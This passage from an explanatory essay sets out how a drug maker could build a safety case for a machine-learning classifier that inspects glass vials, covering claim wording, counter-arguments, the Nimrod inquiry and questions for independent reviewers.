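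The method covers only the machine learning component and concentrates on models that finish learning from labelled examples before use, such as the vial classifier. It takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. If the 2% limit were too lax, the firm could follow every stage correctly and show only that its classifier meets a bad limit.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians, and notes that the process results in 34 items of safety evidence. A small drug maker already produces many of these items for GMP under other names, such as user requirements and test reports.

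None of the GMP rules and drafts that concern the vial firm calls for a safety case by name. The medical guidance that Hawkins cites is for devices, not drugs. For models used with drugs, the FDA draft guidance calls for a *credibility assessment report*, which gives the results of the firm's plan and any departures from it. The firm agrees with the agency whether to submit the report or keep it ready for inspectors.

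A safety case shares much of its content with an FDA credibility report. The FDA's question of interest and context of use would become the top claim and its context, and the test results would become evidence. But the report follows the order of the work, so a reader can see that the firm did what it planned, while a safety case follows the order of the reasoning, which makes unsupported claims easier to notice. A safety case also covers parts of the system outside the model, such as the arm that removes rejected vials. The FDA wants firms to describe a model's limitations and possible biases, but it does not tell them to attach a counter-argument to each claim.

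The vial firm should therefore write the report the FDA expects and put a safety case of a few pages in front of it. The safety case can refer to the report for details, so the firm has to maintain only one version of the evidence.

### Seven claims, from easiest to hardest

Suppose the inspectors have finished correcting the labels, and run 0147 is still the best of the ten. In November 2026 the firm tests the model from that run on 1,000 new vials with critical defects, 500 from each line. It misses eight, four from each line. The firm might want to make seven claims about this model and how it was produced.

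The easiest claim to support is that the deployed file is the tested file. A matching hash at start-up leaves almost no doubt about this. But the hash covers only the parameters. If someone changes the threshold or the software that crops the images, the same file may give different results, so the firm has to check those as well.

The second claim is that the model met its criteria on the stated test. The evidence is the approved protocol, the recorded scores and the log of who had access to the test vials. Eight misses in 1,000 support a miss rate below about 1.4% with 95% confidence, provided the labels are right. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which three specialists labelled first by majority vote and then by adjudicating their disagreements. The same model had 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels.

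The claim that the run record is complete and unaltered since capture is harder to support. The hash chain and the outside timestamps are good evidence that nobody has altered it, and the GPU's usage log could reveal a deleted run. None of them would reveal a run an engineer did on a private computer, or an entry that was false from the start.

To claim that a rerun gives the same parameters on stated hardware, the firm needs full reruns with matching hashes. Even these could miss a rare fault. The firm should also be careful with the word "reproducible". Donaghy and colleagues use it only for identical results across different hardware, so a firm that has tested only one GPU cannot claim reproducibility in that sense.

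The fifth claim is that retrained models will usually pass. The 59 passing runs described earlier would support it, but only for the same images and the same test.

The firm may also want to claim that these parameters came from these data and this code. A full replay is the best evidence for this, but claiming that nothing else contributed would go too far, because the parameters also depend on whatever the publisher of the downloaded network used to train it.

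No available evidence would show that the bought-in base model contains nothing harmful, so the firm should leave out this last claim and report what it looked for instead.

The table gives wordings that the firm could defend if it had gathered all this evidence, and some that it could not.

| Claim | Honest wording | Overstated wording |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed file is the tested file | "At start-up on 4 December 2026, the computers on both lines calculated the hash of the tested parameter file." | "The system on the line is the one we tested." |
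| The model met its criteria | "The model missed 8 of 1,000 vials with critical defects. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 1.5% of vials like these." | "The model catches 99.2% of defects." |
| The record is complete and unaltered | "The entries match the nightly timestamps, and we have accounted for every run the scheduler numbered." | "The record proves how we trained the model." |
| A rerun gives the same parameters | "Two full reruns in October 2026, on GPU 0427 with driver 9.1, gave identical parameters." | "Our training is reproducible." |
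| Retrained models will usually pass | "All 59 runs passed. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of further runs on these images would pass this test." | "Our pipeline reliably produces safe models." |
| The parameters came from these data and this code | "Starting from the downloaded network, the listed images and code produce exactly this file." | "We know everything that went into this model." |
| The base model contains nothing harmful | "One scan and our own tests found no hidden behaviour, but they could have missed some." | "The base model is clean." |

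A firm can also make a claim so narrow that it is useless. The Assurance Case Working Group gives the example "The system is safe on Tuesdays". A claim that the classifier caught 992 particular vials in November would be easy to defend, but patients will receive vials filled later. The firm has to make a claim about those later vials, and it should state the assumption that lets the test results apply to them.

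### Why repeatable training does not make a model safe

If the inspectors who labelled the training images had overlooked most cracks in the necks of vials and marked those images "good", the classifier would learn to accept cracked necks. If training were perfectly repeatable, every rerun with the same seed would produce the same bad classifier, so the firm would learn no more about the classifier's miss rate from a hundred reruns than from one. The same would happen if someone had planted training images to create a backdoor.

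Now suppose the labels are good, but the GPU fails after training and nobody can buy another. The firm will never reproduce those parameters, but it still has the file that contains them. It can test that file on as many vials as it likes, and patients are no worse off.

Reproducible outputs are a weak reason to trust a model, since a classifier that accepts every cracked neck has perfectly reproducible outputs. People in the industry sometimes give them too much weight. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Is Your AI Model Trustworthy And Credible In GMP Processes?*, a June 2026 interview, Gillian Buckley of the drug makers' association PhRMA says that most machine learning models have "a strong baseline of trustworthiness" from the outset, since they give reproducible outputs and generalise. Generalising, meaning working on new cases, would be a good reason for trust, but a firm has to show by testing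 that its model does this rather than assume it.

Repeatable training is still useful in at least three situations. The first is when a firm investigates a failure. If the classifier accepts a cracked vial, the firm may wonder whether a failing GPU corrupted the training run. It can repeat the run on another GPU of the same type, and if the hashes match, a temporary hardware fault was almost certainly not the cause. The engineers can then concentrate on the data, the code and the settings. Without repeatable training, the second run would differ even if there had been no fault, so they would learn very little from it.

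In an audit, the firm can confirm overnight how it made the file, without relying on anyone's log.

Change control may benefit most from training that repeats exactly. Suppose the IT department has to install a security update on the training machine. Afterwards, the engineers repeat an approved run, which takes ten hours. If the final hash is the same, they have good evidence that the update did not affect training with those settings. If runs always differed, they would have to compare groups of runs from before and after the update. With ten runs in each group, this would take more than eight days and could still miss a small effect.

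In all three situations, repeatability helps the firm check its own work. Someone still has to find out whether the model catches cracks.

### The vial safety case

The firm needs a top claim that it can support. "The system is safe" would be a poor choice, because no system is completely safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, passes on advice from two York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that engineers should argue that "the risks are controlled". The firm starts its case as follows:

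- *Claim G1.* On lines 1 and 2, a vial with a critical defect is no more likely to get past the new inspection system than past the inspectors it replaces.
- *Context C1.* The system is the parameter file with hash e95b…4c17, together with the approved threshold, camera, software and reject arm.
- *Context C2.* The vials are filled 10 ml clear glass vials, and a critical defect is any fault on the firm's approved list.
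- *Assumption A1.* The defects on future vials will resemble those in the November test.
- *Strategy S1.* Consider each way a defective vial could get past the system, then consider whether the evidence is trustworthy.

The safety case also needs to include the counter-argument to G1 that the inspectors' 2% miss rate came from an earlier test and the November vials may have been easier. The firm therefore had the inspectors examine the same 1,000 vials, and they missed 21 while the classifier missed eight. This answers the objection for critical defects as a whole, but not for each type.

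Six smaller claims support G1.

| Claim | Evidence | Counter-argument | Answer, and what remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2. The model misses fewer than 2% of vials with critical defects on each line | It missed 4 of 500 on each line, which supports a rate below about 1.8% | Only 60 of the vials had cracked necks. The model caught them all, but its true miss rate for that defect could be almost 5% | The firm accepts a 5% limit for cracked necks until it has collected 149 of them. It does not claim to match the inspectors on this defect |
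| G3. The tested model and settings run on the line | The computers check the hashes of the parameters, the threshold and the software at start-up | Someone could replace the checking program | The IT department repeats the check every month from a separate machine. A change could go unnoticed for some weeks |
| G4. Rejected vials leave the line | The arm removed all 2,000 vials in a test | In August, a rejected vial tipped back onto the belt | The firm added a sensor that stops the line if a rejected vial passes it, then repeated the test. The sensor could fail too, so operators test it every shift |
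| G5. The firm will notice if the model starts to miss more defects | The firm runs 300 known defective vials every week and monitors brightness on each line | A new type of defect would not be among the 300 | Staff examine a sample of accepted vials under a microscope and review complaints. A rare new defect could still reach patients first |
| G6. The test result is trustworthy | Filling records, microscope labels, the access log and the timestamped run record | The developers work near the lines and could have seen the test vials | An employee outside the project collected the vials and locked them away. The firm relies on that person and on the log |
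| G7. Hidden behaviour in the downloaded network is unlikely to let defective vials through | One scan, heat maps for both lines, and limits on who can handle vials before inspection | No test can find a trigger that is absent from the test vials | The firm has no full answer. M. Lind of the quality unit accepts the risk and records the reasons |

The firm leaves out the claims about rerunning training and about retrained models. Hawkins advises that everything in the main argument should have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to the hazard, and a training run's failure to repeat does not cause a defective vial to get through. The firm could mention its matching reruns under G6, because they give some assurance that the training record is right. If it later wants to test retrained models less thoroughly, it will have to add and support a claim about its training process.

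Hawkins separates the main argument, which is about risk, from two other kinds. *Confidence arguments*, such as G6, are about whether the evidence is good, and *operational arguments*, such as G5, depend on what people do after release. If an author mixes all three, readers struggle to find the reasoning about risk. Some of the evidence for operational arguments will not exist until the system is in use. On the day of release, the firm can show that it has a weekly test and staff trained to run it, but it has no results yet.

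The counter-argument to G4 changed the machine itself. Hawkins gives a similar example, a simplified safety case for an insulin pump. The developers list three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When they learn of allergic reactions to the materials in such pumps, they add this hazard to the list and write a new claim about it, which they must support with evidence. In GSN, a dashed arrow would connect the report of allergic reactions to the list of hazards it challenges. A cross marks anything that a challenge has defeated.

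Hawkins describes five ways developers can respond to a counter-argument: change the system, rebut the counter-argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or arrange to monitor for the problem. He recommends keeping answered counter-arguments on record, perhaps in a separate view so they do not clutter the main argument.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had outsourced to the manufacturers.

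Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave adds that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with when the manufacturers handed the safety case over. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

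He calls many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that the equipment was safe without examining how it might be unsafe. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a conclusion one already holds. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, makes the same complaint. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but accept confirmation bias as a credible one.

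The vial firm is exposed to the same bias. Its engineers have worked on the classifier for months, its managers have paid for the cameras, and everybody would like it to pass. The tidy structure of a safety case could make a weak argument look strong. Haddon-Cave warns that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and has seen diagrams yards long.

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators and maintenance staff a major part in the work. Operators would have helped the vial firm, since they were the most likely to have seen a rejected vial tip back onto the belt.

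Hawkins proposes that developers look for counter-arguments each time they add a level to the argument, while they can still change the design, and that people who did not write the case also review it. This is sensible, but there is little evidence for it, because he demonstrates the method only on the simplified pump and leaves fuller examples and trials by independent developers to future work. Developers also choose which counter-arguments to record, and they may pick the ones they can answer. A list of answered objections could then make everyone more confident than before. Independent reviewers should therefore bring objections of their own, and the firm should leave an objection open when it has no good answer, as it does for G7.

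ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, advises its inspectors to watch for a "good news culture" in which authors play down difficulties and uncertainty. Its guide suggests a better attitude, "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", and describes cases in which authors make an unsupported assumption early on and treat it as fact in later sections. This could easily happen with A1 in the vial case. A year after release, a manager might write that the classifier "misses fewer than 2% of defects", forgetting that this depended on future defects resembling those in the November test.

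### Questions for the reviewer

The reviewer should not have helped to write the case. The Assurance Case Working Group's standard recommends that reviewers understand the argument and check that its parts connect before they try to defeat it. They can defeat it in two ways. *Rebuttal* means finding evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a cracked vial that the system accepted. *Undercutting* means showing that the evidence could be true and the claim still false. In the standard's example, a driver travelling at 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit until one learns that the road is private.

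For the vial case, the reviewer could ask:

1. What does the top claim leave out, and could a manager or an inspector read it as a broader promise?
2. In what other ways could a defective vial reach a patient? The table does not mention a vial that an operator puts back on the line by hand after a jam.
3. Does each test concern the version now in use? Results for an earlier model or an older camera program may be irrelevant.
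4. Do separate pieces of evidence share a weakness? The classifier's miss rate and the inspectors' miss rate both depend on the same microscope labels.
5. Has the firm used the same safety margin twice? It might point to the gap between 1.4% and 2% to excuse a few doubtful labels, and later point to the same gap to excuse a fading lamp.
6. Which assumptions has nobody tested, and who would notice if one stopped being true?
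7. Which failed runs, excluded vials or complaints are missing from the case?
8. Which counter-arguments remain unanswered, and who accepted the risk? If the firm has answered every one, did anybody look hard enough?
9. Does the evidence exist, and does it support the claim? The reviewer should choose a number, such as the four misses on line 2, and trace it back to the images and the original scores.
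10. What result would make the firm stop using the classifier, and who has the authority to stop the line?
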